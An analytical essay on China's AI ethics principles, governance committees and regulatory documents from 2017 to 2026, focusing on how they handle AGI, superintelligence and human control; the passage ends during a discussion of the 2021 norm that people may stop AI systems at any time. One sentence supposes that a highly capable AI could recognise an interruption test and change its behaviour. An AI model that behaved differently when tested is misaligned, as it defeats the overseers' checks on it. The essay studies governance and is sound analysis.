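# China's AI ethics principles and governance bodies, and their treatment of long-term AI risk

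## Who writes AI ethics in China, and what force each document has

Since 2019, research institutes, expert committees and ministries in China have published many documents on AI ethics, including statements of principle, norms, rules for reviewing research, and safety frameworks. Many deal with privacy, discrimination and accountability. Some also discuss the longer term, including AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the risk that people lose control of it, and how humans might live alongside it. Some authors want AI to stay under human control permanently, while others want to prepare humans and advanced AI to live together. How much weight either view carries depends a good deal on who wrote the document, for which body, and whether anyone has to follow it.

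Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all cognitive abilities. Superintelligence, which some Chinese authors call ASI, surpasses humans in all of them. In a 2021 Chinese survey, "strong AI" covers both. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People can stop a well-controlled system whatever its goals. Alignment is a separate safeguard that means making a system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values, so a well-aligned system would act as people wish even if nobody could stop it.

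### The 2017 plan

The official documents go back to a plan that is mainly about industrial growth. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to the English translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, more than 400 billion by 2025 and more than one trillion by 2030. The State Council set goals for ethics on the same timetable, starting with the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it wanted an initial system of laws, norms and policies, along with the ability to assess and control AI security, and by 2030 a more complete system.

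The State Council put the tasks on ethics under a heading about laws and norms "that promote the development of AI", which suggests it saw ethics as a way to help the technology develop. Officials were to study civil and criminal liability, set up a system for tracing and assigning responsibility, write a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and prepare for emergencies in complex AI scenarios.

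The plan says little about the long term. The State Council told officials to watch AI's effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, so that AI stays "secure and controllable". It also proposed international work on safety supervision and on "robot alienation", a term it didn't explain. The plan's passages on ethics and safety supervision don't mention AI that surpasses people, and the word "controllable" isn't clear evidence of concern about it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of several countries' policies, cites Webster's observation that "secure/safe and controllable" fits broader trends in Chinese digital governance. An official who asks for controllable AI may mean a system that a regulator can inspect, and may never have thought about a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

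The plan also placed an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and called for a strategy advisory committee. Both began work in November 2017, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's CSET. Fifteen ministries and commissions sent representatives to the office, and the committee had 27 members. MOST was therefore leading AI policy when the first ethics texts were due.

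### The gene-edited babies and the national ethics committee

China set up its top ethics body in response to a scandal in genetics. In late 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of two babies to make them immune to HIV. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, according to China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019). The case involved forged ethics review forms. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, an article on Chinese embryo research law, the forgery persuaded the government that its ethics review system could not handle risky research. In May 2019 four Chinese ethics scholars called in the journal *Nature* for clearer rules and severe punishment. One of them, Zhai Xiaomei of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told China Daily that each government department had its own standards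 and that many projects escaped oversight.

On 24 July 2019 the Communist Party's commission for deepening reform approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (China Daily, *National science and technology ethics committee*, 2019). Xi Jinping headed that commission, according to a *Nature* report that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. The committee later set up sub-committees for life sciences, medicine and AI (Caixin Global, *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research*, 2023). Zhai had named AI from the start as one of the reasons for a national body, although it had played no part in the scandal, and she said that technologies such as brain science and AI could affect the future of humanity.

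Accounts differ on the year the committee was founded. The article on embryo research gives 2019, and *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* gives 2020. Both are probably right in a sense, with the Party approving the plan in 2019 and the committee starting work in 2020. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist on the AI sub-committee, lists his seat as starting in 2020 in *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on the website of his research project, BrainCog.

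In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council defined the committee's job in a joint policy document. In CSET's translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), that job is "guiding, coordinating, and promoting" ethics governance across the country and drawing up a list of high-risk research. MOST runs the committee's secretariat, and the member institutions write norms and supervise in their own fields. The Opinions also require every organisation that works on AI to have an ethics review committee, a kind of body already familiar in biomedicine. These committees sit inside universities, companies and institutes, and research that carries ethical risk needs their approval.

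A year later the Party reorganised the top of the system. It kept the ethics committee, which now reports to a new Central Science and Technology Commission and serves as one of its expert bodies, according to PolicyCN's *Details of new Central SciTech Commission revealed*. South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* reported that Ding, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, heads the commission.

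The ethics committee's title does not make its role quite clear, but two sets of rules from 2023 suggest that it advises and has a say over drafts, while a Party body above it can decide. In February, four government departments issued measures on medical research ethics. The covering notice of the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023) states that the ethics committee had deliberated on and passed the measures, and that the State Council had agreed. In September, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review for science in general. The notice in MOST's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) names the Central Science and Technology Commission as the body that consented. In both cases, ministries put the rules into force. The ethics committee may also be overstretched. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a study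 of biomedical research in China, criticises the breadth of the field that each sub-committee has to cover and recommends working groups for particular technologies.

### The other bodies

The national governance committee is smaller than the ethics committee and deals only with AI. The two are easy to confuse, partly because English translations of the governance committee's name vary. MOST created the governance committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, so its role is advisory. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) lists seven members. The chair was Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. Li Renhan, Huang Tiejun and Gao Qiqi came from other universities, and Zeng Yi came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two members came from companies, Zhou Bowen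 from JD.com and Yin Qi from Megvii. The committee published eight principles in June 2019 and more detailed ethical norms in September 2021.

Binding rules come from ministries and agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China has led regulation of recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, as Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise for AI safety, explained in the talk *AI Policy in China* (2024). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has become more prominent since then. It led the drafting of ethics measures specific to AI, which reached a final trial version in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. A month later, MIIT began piloting AI ethics review in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review,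 services* (2026).

Standards committees turn general demands into technical ones. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes voluntary standards and has issued a framework on AI safety. MIIT has its own AI standards committee. According to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024), its work includes model evaluation and risk management, and its 41 members include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Large AI companies therefore help draft the standards that apply to their own products. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

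Professional associations have no power to regulate, though some of them moved early. AI Business' *Leading AI Scientist Appointed To Form China's Ethics Board* (2019) reported in January that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had appointed the roboticist Chen Xiaoping to form an ethics committee. Chen said ethics needed discussion because AI was nearing large-scale use, and that there would have been no need if the technology had been far from application. Taken strictly, that argument would have ruled out discussing AGI in 2019, and not everyone accepted it. That May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by MOST and the city of Beijing, released principles that included a part on long-term planning. Three days later an industry association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, published a draft self-discipline pledge.

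The 2022 Opinions called for a China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. The society was still "in preparation" in November 2025, when it helped to organise a forum on AI, according to Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025).

### From principles to law

The documents from these bodies form a rough ladder. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

| Kind of document | Example | Issuer | Who can act on a breach | Source |
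|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles from an institute | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | BAAI | Nobody with legal power | New America |
| Norms from an expert committee | Ethical norms for new-generation AI, September 2021 | National governance committee | Nobody directly | New America, on the committee's advisory role |
| Technical standard | Safety document for generative AI, February 2024 | TC260 | The Cyberspace Administration, indirectly | Ng |
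| Ministerial measures | Trial measures for ethics review, September 2023 | MOST and nine other bodies | The researcher's own institution, then the responsible ministry or local authority | CSET, on the division of duties |
| Law | Science and Technology Progress Law, revised 2021 | National People's Congress | MOST, through a database of serious offenders | *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* |

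*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* said in 2019 that the Chinese principles, like such guidelines elsewhere, were not legally enforceable. That was correct for each text taken alone, but Chinese officials use non-binding texts as material for more forceful ones. The 2021 norms, reprinted in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), offer only "ethical guidance", but their preamble presents them as a way to carry out the 2017 plan and spell out the 2019 principles. In the 2022 Opinions, the Party and the State Council promised to turn important ethics norms into laws and regulations.

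A voluntary standard can also gain force from a binding rule. Providers of generative AI must register their services, and must first assess the safety of their own models. Ng explained that these self-assessments largely follow TC260's February 2024 document. A company that ignored the document would break no law, but it would have trouble registering. Ng thought that if regulators came to worry about AI's role in biological weapons, they could add a test for it to the self-assessment.

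A document's label is a poor guide to its rank. *What counts as an embryo?*, a comparison of Asian rules on embryo models, notes that MOST's April 2025 "guidelines" on human organoid research count as binding norms despite their name. "Trial" measures apply from the day they take effect. The 2022 Opinions do not fit any level of the hierarchy. They are not a statute, but they come from the top of Party and state, and they list penalties: an order to stop the research, recovery of funding, loss of honours, a temporary ban from government-funded projects and, for Party members, Party discipline. Even so, CSET's translator points out that the final version has a less weighty title than MOST's draft, which was called "Guiding Opinions".

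When Ng spoke in October 2024, China still had no national AI law, which would carry more force than the other documents. The government had announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars had written drafts with special requirements for very large AI systems. But a senior official of the National People's Congress had suggested he preferred to apply existing regulations flexibly and try out policies locally.

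### One scientist on many committees

Some people sit on several of these bodies, so counting the bodies overstates how many people are involved. The clearest case is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI. By his own list, he has been a member of the national governance committee since 2019 and of the national ethics committee's AI sub-committee since 2020. In 2021 he became chair of the Academy's own ethics committee for information technology and AI, and deputy chair of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's committee on governance and trustworthiness. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* adds that he founded the Center for Long-term AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and superalignment, the alignment of AI systems much more capable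 than the people who supervise them.

He has also advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge were among the leaders of the group behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the advisory board of a Cambridge project on types of AGI and their risks, so he was in contact with foreign research on long-term risk before the first Chinese principles appeared.

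The circle also includes bioethicists. Zeng joined two of them, Zhai Xiaomei and Qiu Renzong, in a panel discussion published in *Research ethics* (Jia, 2020).

When a concern about advanced AI appears in an institute's principles, then in those of a ministry's committee, and later in an international report, the same person may have introduced it each time, so the three documents may not be independent endorsements. But a shared member doesn't prove authorship. Zeng held one of seven seats on the national governance committee, which another man chaired, and outsiders also contributed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. Crediting Zeng with a particular clause requires further evidence, such as a close match with something he had already published under his own name.

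## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

There is good evidence of Zeng Yi's authorship of the Beijing AI Principles. The published text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, names him as lead drafter. The year before, in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles, nearly all foreign, and listed what those principles lacked. The Beijing text has a passage for each gap they listed.

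BAAI released the principles on 25 May 2019. Before that, it led a deliberation among universities and companies, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the principles on the day of their release. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, also listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. The drafters' list includes the alliance but not the three companies, which Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) mentions as participants in the alliance. The companies therefore seem to have supported the principles through the alliance, which commits them to less than signing individually would.

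No ministry appears on the list. TechNode wrote that MOST had "very likely" approved the text. This is a guess, though a MOST research centre had supported Zeng's 2018 study.

China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) gives 25 May as the day of the release. Several sources, among them TechNode and New America, give 28 May, which can't be right because Xinhua reported the release on the 26th. The news probably spread in English a few days late, as the China Daily article is itself dated 28 May. A reprint in a German data protection journal, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), also gives 28 May. Its opening sentence is almost identical to TechNode's, so the two presumably share a source.

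More seriously, some secondary pages credit BAAI with the eight principles that the national governance committee published on 17 June 2019. You On AI Field Guide's *The Beijing AI Principles*, for instance, gives the right date and drafter but lists the committee's eight principles instead of the fifteen in the Beijing text.

### The 2018 comparison

Thirteen of the 27 documents that Zeng and colleagues collected came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, ten from companies, and four from governments or their advisers. The only Chinese one was Zeng's own, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018. He based them on the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, and they favour a positive symbiosis between humans and machines, according to MERICS.

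The method was a word search with some help from machine learning. The researchers took the wording of each principle, usually just its title, with enough of the commentary to make it intelligible. They chose ten topics, including privacy, safety, accountability and "AGI/ASI", and wrote a short list of keywords for each. Since authors use different words for the same idea, they then lengthened the lists with word2vec, a technique that turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) according to the words that tend to appear near it. Google had trained the vectors on news text. Words with similar uses have vectors u and v that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar:

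cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 means that two words appear in similar contexts. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this score and cut the list at the first word that had clearly drifted from the keyword's meaning. The list for "fairness" included "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". A document covered a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list, and its coverage was the share of the ten topics it covered.

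A single mention of a topic was enough to count, so the score shows which topics a document covered but is little guide to how seriously its writers took them. The Harmonious AI Principles covered eight topics and tied for seventh place, but ranked only sixteenth by keywords because they went into little detail, as the researchers acknowledge even though the document came from their own side. Keywords can also mislead, since "race" may refer to an arms race or to discrimination. The study also found that governments mentioned accountability significantly less than academic bodies did, but I would not put much weight on that because the sample had only four government documents.

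Based on the comparison, Zeng and colleagues recommended that companies and academics take safety more seriously, and that people who write AI principles plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 documents left out. They also recommended that principles move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design, which would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

The word search supports the recommendation on AGI but cannot support the one on harmony, which is a philosophical position. The fact that most authors put humans at the centre doesn't show that they were wrong to do so. Some of the 27 had deliberately taken the opposite view. IEEE, the engineers' association, wanted AI to remain subordinate to human judgment and control for the foreseeable future, and IBM held that its systems would not realistically become conscious.

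### The fifteen principles

The Beijing AI Principles fall into three groups. Under the seven on research and development, AI should advance civilisation and sustainable development (Do Good), serve humanity, conform to human values and respect privacy, dignity and freedom (For Humanity). Developers should consider the social and legal effects of their products (Be Responsible), keep improving the robustness and controllability of their systems (Control Risks), and reduce bias while making systems easier to explain and trace (Be Ethical). They should also design for people whom AI products tend to neglect (Be Diverse and Inclusive) and set up open platforms to prevent data monopolies (Open and Share).

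Three principles cover the use of AI. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended (Use Wisely and Properly). People affected by a system should be able to give informed consent and later revoke it (Informed-consent). They should also get education that helps them adapt to AI, emotionally as well as technically (Education and Training).

Five principles deal with governance. Under Adaptation and Moderation, authorities should revise their rules as the technology changes, and under Subdivision and Implementation, they should write more detailed guidelines for specific fields. The other three, on long-term planning, cooperation and employment, have the longest time horizons.

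### Long-term Planning

This principle encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". It also recommends considering "strategic designs" so that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature".

"Always" sets a very high standard, but the drafters write only that research "should be encouraged" and designs "should be considered". They don't say who should do this work, at what level of capability a developer should stop, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* overstates the passage by summarising it as a call for continuous preventive policy.

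The Long-term Planning principle sets benefit to society and nature as its standard. The Beijing AI Principles mention controllability only under Control Risks, in a sentence about data, the AI system and its surroundings. A superintelligence that nobody could switch off would satisfy Long-term Planning as written if it served society and nature well. Supporters of permanent human control would regard that as a serious omission, since people would have no remedy if the system later stopped being beneficial. The principle is only two sentences long, and the drafters may not have thought this case through.

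*Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides by Zeng from 2020, suggests why he included augmented intelligence, which seems out of place beside AGI. He drew one path on which machines become more like humans and another on which humans become more like machines. The paths meet in "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings", a label under which he put AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence. On this view, long-term risk also comes from how people change themselves. However, the slides came a year after the principles, and the other drafters may have had something simpler in mind.

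In 2019 it was still unusual for a Chinese public body to mention superintelligence. TechNode gave BAAI credit for doing so and found the OECD's principles, published three days earlier, bland by comparison. Some earlier documents from outside China had also looked to the long term. The Asilomar principles of 2017, which Zeng had included in his comparison, urged caution about AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's 2018 charter was about AGI. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, therefore overstated the difference in an essay for the British foundation Nesta, which called the Beijing principles' long-term outlook unique among global principles.

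### Harmony and Cooperation

The Beijing AI Principles call for cooperation across disciplines, sectors and regions to "avoid malicious AI race", share experience of governance, and cope with AI's effects through the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". They define neither phrase. The word "malicious" allows any country to take part in a race and call its own conduct benign. Without it, the principle would be hard to reconcile with the State Council's 2017 plan for China to lead the world in AI.

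"Optimizing Symbiosis" is harder to define because Zeng has explained it in two ways. When BAAI released the principles, he spoke of symbiosis between groups of people, telling Xinhua that he hoped for cooperation among organisations, institutions and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". Gal reports a broader explanation from him, in which all forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition, with particular relevance to humans and machines. In the slides, Zeng combines the two. He traces the phrase to Confucian harmony of about 500 BCE and extends it from the self, the family and governments to different races and countries, and then to humans and AI. He also points to the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, so he doesn't claim the idea for China alone.

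The last extension needs an argument, and the slides don't include one. Families and countries have interests and can reach agreements with each other, but it is an open question whether a machine has any interests. Zeng writes in the same slides that "we do not have machines that understand". The partner in this symbiosis would therefore have to be some future AI, and the case for harmony with it depends on what that AI is like.

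Zeng also drew a map of the visions that guide AI development, with "human centric" at one pole and "ecology/cosmos centric" at the other. It includes trustworthy AI (the European Union's expert group), human-centred AI (Stanford and Japan), human-compatible AI (Berkeley) and friendly AI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He put the Beijing principles under "AI for Sustainable Development", together with the United Arab Emirates. "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" share a separate entry with no organisation listed, so by his own classification the Beijing principles do not fully express his ideal.

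In June 2019 Zeng told a reporter that many companies were developing human-centric AI, but that "from China's point of view" the aim was harmony between humans and ecology (CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019)). The *Beijing AI Principles* mention nature repeatedly, but they are also human-centred, requiring AI to serve humanity and conform to human values. Unlike the later *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), they never describe AI as a form of life.

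### Optimizing Employment

The Beijing AI Principles call for an "inclusive attitude" towards AI's possible effects on jobs and a "cautious attitude" towards applications that could affect employment on a huge scale. They don't specify how many jobs would count as huge, or what caution would involve, such as a delay or compensation for workers. They also encourage new forms of work that "give full play to human advantages and characteristics".

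That advice makes sense as long as humans have advantages over AI. AGI would eliminate those advantages in cognitive work, though some might remain in physical work or in jobs where customers want a human. The Beijing AI Principles mention AGI a few lines later but do not connect it to this advice.

### What an engineer could check

Compliance with some of the principles could be tested. Informed consent is the easiest to check, since a service either lets people withdraw their data or doesn't. Traceability, which falls under "Be Ethical", could be tested by checking whether an outsider can reconstruct a decision from the system's logs. An engineer can test robustness by feeding a system damaged or unusual inputs and counting the failures, and controllability by interrupting it in the middle of a task to see whether it stops. Bias is harder to test because someone has to choose which groups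 to compare and what kind of equality counts. The Beijing AI Principles call only for systems that are "as fair as possible", and they don't set a pass mark for any of the other tests.

Zeng's slides include a case where such a check would have helped. Chinese food delivery platforms used an algorithm to plan their riders' trips. According to Zeng, it treated one rider's fast delivery as proof that the others could speed up too, and those who failed lost money. Riders could keep up by breaking traffic rules, but they risked their lives doing so. Control Risks covers the safety of the environment in which a system operates. An engineer applying it could have compared the algorithm's delivery times with how long the trips take a rider who stops at red lights.

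No comparable test exists for Do Good or For Humanity. A company selling facial recognition could sincerely claim to satisfy both. The governance principles mostly concern institutions, so an outsider can at best check whether the institutions did what the drafters asked. Under the Subdivision and Implementation principle, particular fields should have their own guidelines, such as *Artificial Intelligence for Children*. That document covers a narrower subject, but its headings, such as dignity, growth and fairness, are no easier to measure than the 2019 principles.

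Long-term Planning is the hardest principle to verify. One could count research projects on the risks of superintelligence, but nobody can verify today that AI will always be beneficial. Testing whether a current product can be interrupted also reveals little about a much more capable system, which might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

The Beijing AI Principles also include no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. For example, "Open and Share" favours releasing a powerful model, but "Control Risks" may forbid it because the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

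### The complaint, and the drafters' answer

TechNode called the text "yet another list of feel-good sentiments". Its writer believed the team was sincere, but said that all such lists lacked the technical detail needed to build systems that follow them. The writer also had a political objection. State-funded researchers had published models in 2018 that could identify a person's ethnicity, and in the month BAAI released its principles, Alibaba brought a city management system with 1,100 facial recognition cameras to Shanghai.

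MERICS made a similar criticism in 2021. It found a gap between principles and practice everywhere, but an especially wide one in China, where the Party ranks state control and political security above individual rights. MERICS added that China's leaders see no contradiction because they regard stability as the highest collective good. Neither critic draws the long-term implication that, if the standard for superintelligence is benefit to society, much depends on who decides what benefits society, which the drafters did not specify.

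Gal and MERICS both describe the Beijing text as applied and action-oriented, which seems to conflict with TechNode's complaint. I think they are judging it against different standards. The text is fairly practical compared with the OECD's five single-sentence principles, because it gives separate duties to developers, users and institutions, but it lacks detail as a specification for an engineer.

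Zeng and BAAI do not appear to have answered TechNode directly, but their published statements partly address its criticism. On the charge that the text is generic, Zeng holds that no set of principles is complete and that different sets should complement one another. By October 2020 he had counted at least 76 proposals worldwide, none of which covered more than 70 per cent of the finer topics he was tracking. This is a reasonable defence of having many sets of principles, but it doesn't address vagueness, since combining vague principles doesn't make them more specific.

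The drafters called their text an initiative and never claimed that it was binding. Zeng told Xinhua that it expressed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". The drafters left the details to later guidelines, and in 2020 Zeng listed MOST's pilot areas and open platforms among the places where principles would be put into practice. I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022) reported that BAAI hosted a forum titled "From Principles to Practices" in June 2022, so implementation was evidently still under discussion three years after the principles were published.

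Zeng did discuss surveillance in his slides. He presented a survey of 1,137 people who still cared about privacy during the pandemic, and he attacked the use of facial and emotion recognition in classrooms, asking how growing up under it would affect children. His examples come from schools, public health and food delivery, and do not include police use of facial recognition, the critics' main concern.

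### Do the principles converge?

The Linking project continued as an online database and grew to more than 100 frameworks. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) used it to argue that cultures are converging on common values for AI. Younas found ten recurring themes, including fairness, privacy, safety and "long-term responsibility". Different traditions base these themes on different ideas, so fairness may mean equity in rights-based Western ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law. Younas concludes that cultures produce AI ethics together, through contact with one another.

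The evidence for this is weak. Younas describes the themes as the product of an "interpretive reading" of the project's keyword categories, and reports no counts or statistical tests. Zeng's team chose the original categories by hand, so finding fairness, privacy and safety among them partly reflects the team's own choices. Younas also notes that many frameworks resemble each other and takes this as a sign of dialogue, but it could equally be a sign of copying. Frameworks that use the same word may also disagree about its meaning, as the three versions of fairness show.

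Younas also argues that many non-Western traditions don't treat the arrival of a powerful new being as a catastrophe, and that people could therefore meet advanced AI with less dread. This would support Zeng's hopes for harmony. But one of the examples is the Dajjal, a great deceiver in Islamic tradition, which offers little reassurance. Stories about powerful beings are also evidence of what people have expected from them, and an actual superintelligence might behave quite differently. The 2018 comparison found little agreement about superintelligence because most of the documents did not discuss it or AGI.

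## The national governance committee's principles of 2019 and norms of 2021

About three weeks after BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, the national governance committee, which advises MOST, published its own set. The Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence, of 17 June 2019, were the committee's main task that year. According to the introduction to the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted widely. The eight principles are:

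1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should increase humanity's common well-being, conform to human values and promote harmony between humans and machines.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should eliminate bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should help the environment, narrow regional gaps and support disadvantaged groups, without data or platform monopolies.
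4. Respect for privacy: people should be able to know and choose how others use their data, and to withdraw permission.
5. Security and controllability: developers should keep making systems more transparent, reliable and controllable, and learn to assess their safety.
6. Shared responsibility: developers and users should obey the law and ethical standards, and it should be clear who answers for what.
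7. Open collaboration: countries, disciplines and sectors should work together towards an international framework.
8. Agile governance: authorities should find and resolve risks promptly, and study the risks of more advanced AI.

### "More advanced AI"

Under agile governance, authorities adjust their rules as problems appear rather than trying to settle everything beforehand. This suits harms that people can notice and undo. If a bank's software rejects too many applications from women, the bank can correct the software and reconsider the applications. But by the time people noticed they had lost control of an AI system, they might no longer be able to correct it.

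The last sentence of the eighth principle partly fills this gap. It calls for continuous research and foresight on the potential risks of future "more advanced AI", so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. New America translates the phrase as "increasingly advanced AI", while the English version in China Daily, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "higher level of AI in the future". The Chinese is a comparative with no threshold attached. It could refer to superintelligence or to slightly better facial recognition, and an institute that studied only facial recognition could claim to have followed the principle. The Beijing AI Principles name both AGI and superintelligence, and Zeng Yi worked on both documents, so the committee almost certainly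 knew the terms.

No committee member appears to have explained the omission in public, but some remarks from the launch offer clues. Li Renhan, a member from Shanghai University, told China Daily that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulators should leave it room to grow. Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, also quotes the chairman, Xue Lan, who listed data privacy, machine ethics, safety and misuse as issues that AI had raised, and gave faked videos as an example. All of these were current problems. Zeng looked further ahead, telling CGTN (2019) that "we need to have strategic research to predict the future".

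Fung and Etienne (2021) offer a broader explanation in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, a comparison of Chinese and European AI ethics. They describe Chinese leaders, many of them trained in science or engineering, as pragmatists who focus on what AI does now rather than what it might become. They consider the government unlikely to regulate broadly before AI has caused serious harm in particular areas. The Chinese researchers Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) similarly recommended extending AI oversight in stages as the technology advanced.

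This evidence is inconclusive, because Li was talking about regulation in general, and Fung and Etienne's account can't be a complete explanation when the eighth principle itself asks for research on what AI might become. It is at least as likely that "more advanced AI" was simply a phrase both Li and Zeng could accept, since seven people from universities and companies, working under a ministry, had to agree on a text.

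### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which are much more detailed than the 2019 principles. They contain six general norms and eighteen specific ones, in 25 articles. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), lists the general norms as advancing human welfare, promoting fairness and justice, protecting privacy and security, ensuring controllability and trustworthiness, strengthening accountability, and improving people's knowledge of ethics. Under the last norm, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks.

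The committee then divided the specific norms by activity. "Management" includes strategic planning, lawmaking, standards and supervision, so its five norms apply largely to officials. Under these norms, officials should govern in an agile way without chasing quick results, set an example, exercise their powers properly, prevent risks, and stay open to different interests and technologies. According to the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, preventing risks includes monitoring, assessment and early warning, along with "bottom-line thinking", a Party expression for preparing for the worst case.

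Four of the norms cover research and development. Researchers should review their own work and refuse projects that violate ethics. They should also improve the quality of their data, make algorithms safer and more transparent, and avoid bias. The norm on algorithms lists properties that systems should gradually acquire, including that people can verify, audit, trace and predict what the systems do. The 2019 principles did not include predictability, which is hard to achieve in large neural networks because their developers often can't tell in advance what a new model will be able to do.

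Suppliers, who produce, run and sell AI products, also have four norms. They must respect market rules and control quality. They must tell users when a product contains AI and what its limits are, and give them a simple way to turn the AI function on or off. For emergencies, suppliers should have response plans and compensation arrangements, watch for system-wide failures, and be ready to help others lawfully intervene in a system.

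The last five norms are for users, who include individuals and organisations that buy AI. They should use AI with good intentions, avoid misusing it, never use it illegally, report security holes and gaps in regulation, and learn to operate it properly, including in an emergency.

Many of these norms are concrete enough for an outsider to check, which was rarely true of the Beijing AI Principles. They took effect on the day of publication, but CSET points out that the committee specified neither enforcement nor punishment. The committee kept the right to interpret the Norms and invited ministries, companies and universities to write more specific ones. The Norms and the 2019 Principles both came from this advisory committee and neither is a law, though databases can give a different impression. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* labels the Norms as not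 enacted, while AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the earlier text as enacted by the central government.

The committee's principles and norms have had some influence on later documents. Under the binding measures of April 2026, ethics reviews of AI should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). These closely match three of the six headings in the 2021 norms.

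### The power to decide, withdraw and stop

The general norm on controllability matters most for the long term. Under it, people have full power to make their own decisions, as well as the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and to stop an AI system at any time. The committee concluded that AI must remain "always under human control".

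With present-day products, the first two rights would let a bank customer ask for a human clerk or leave a chatbot conversation halfway through. The supply norms add a duty to provide a simple way out, and the use norms add a duty to respect other people's choice not to use AI.

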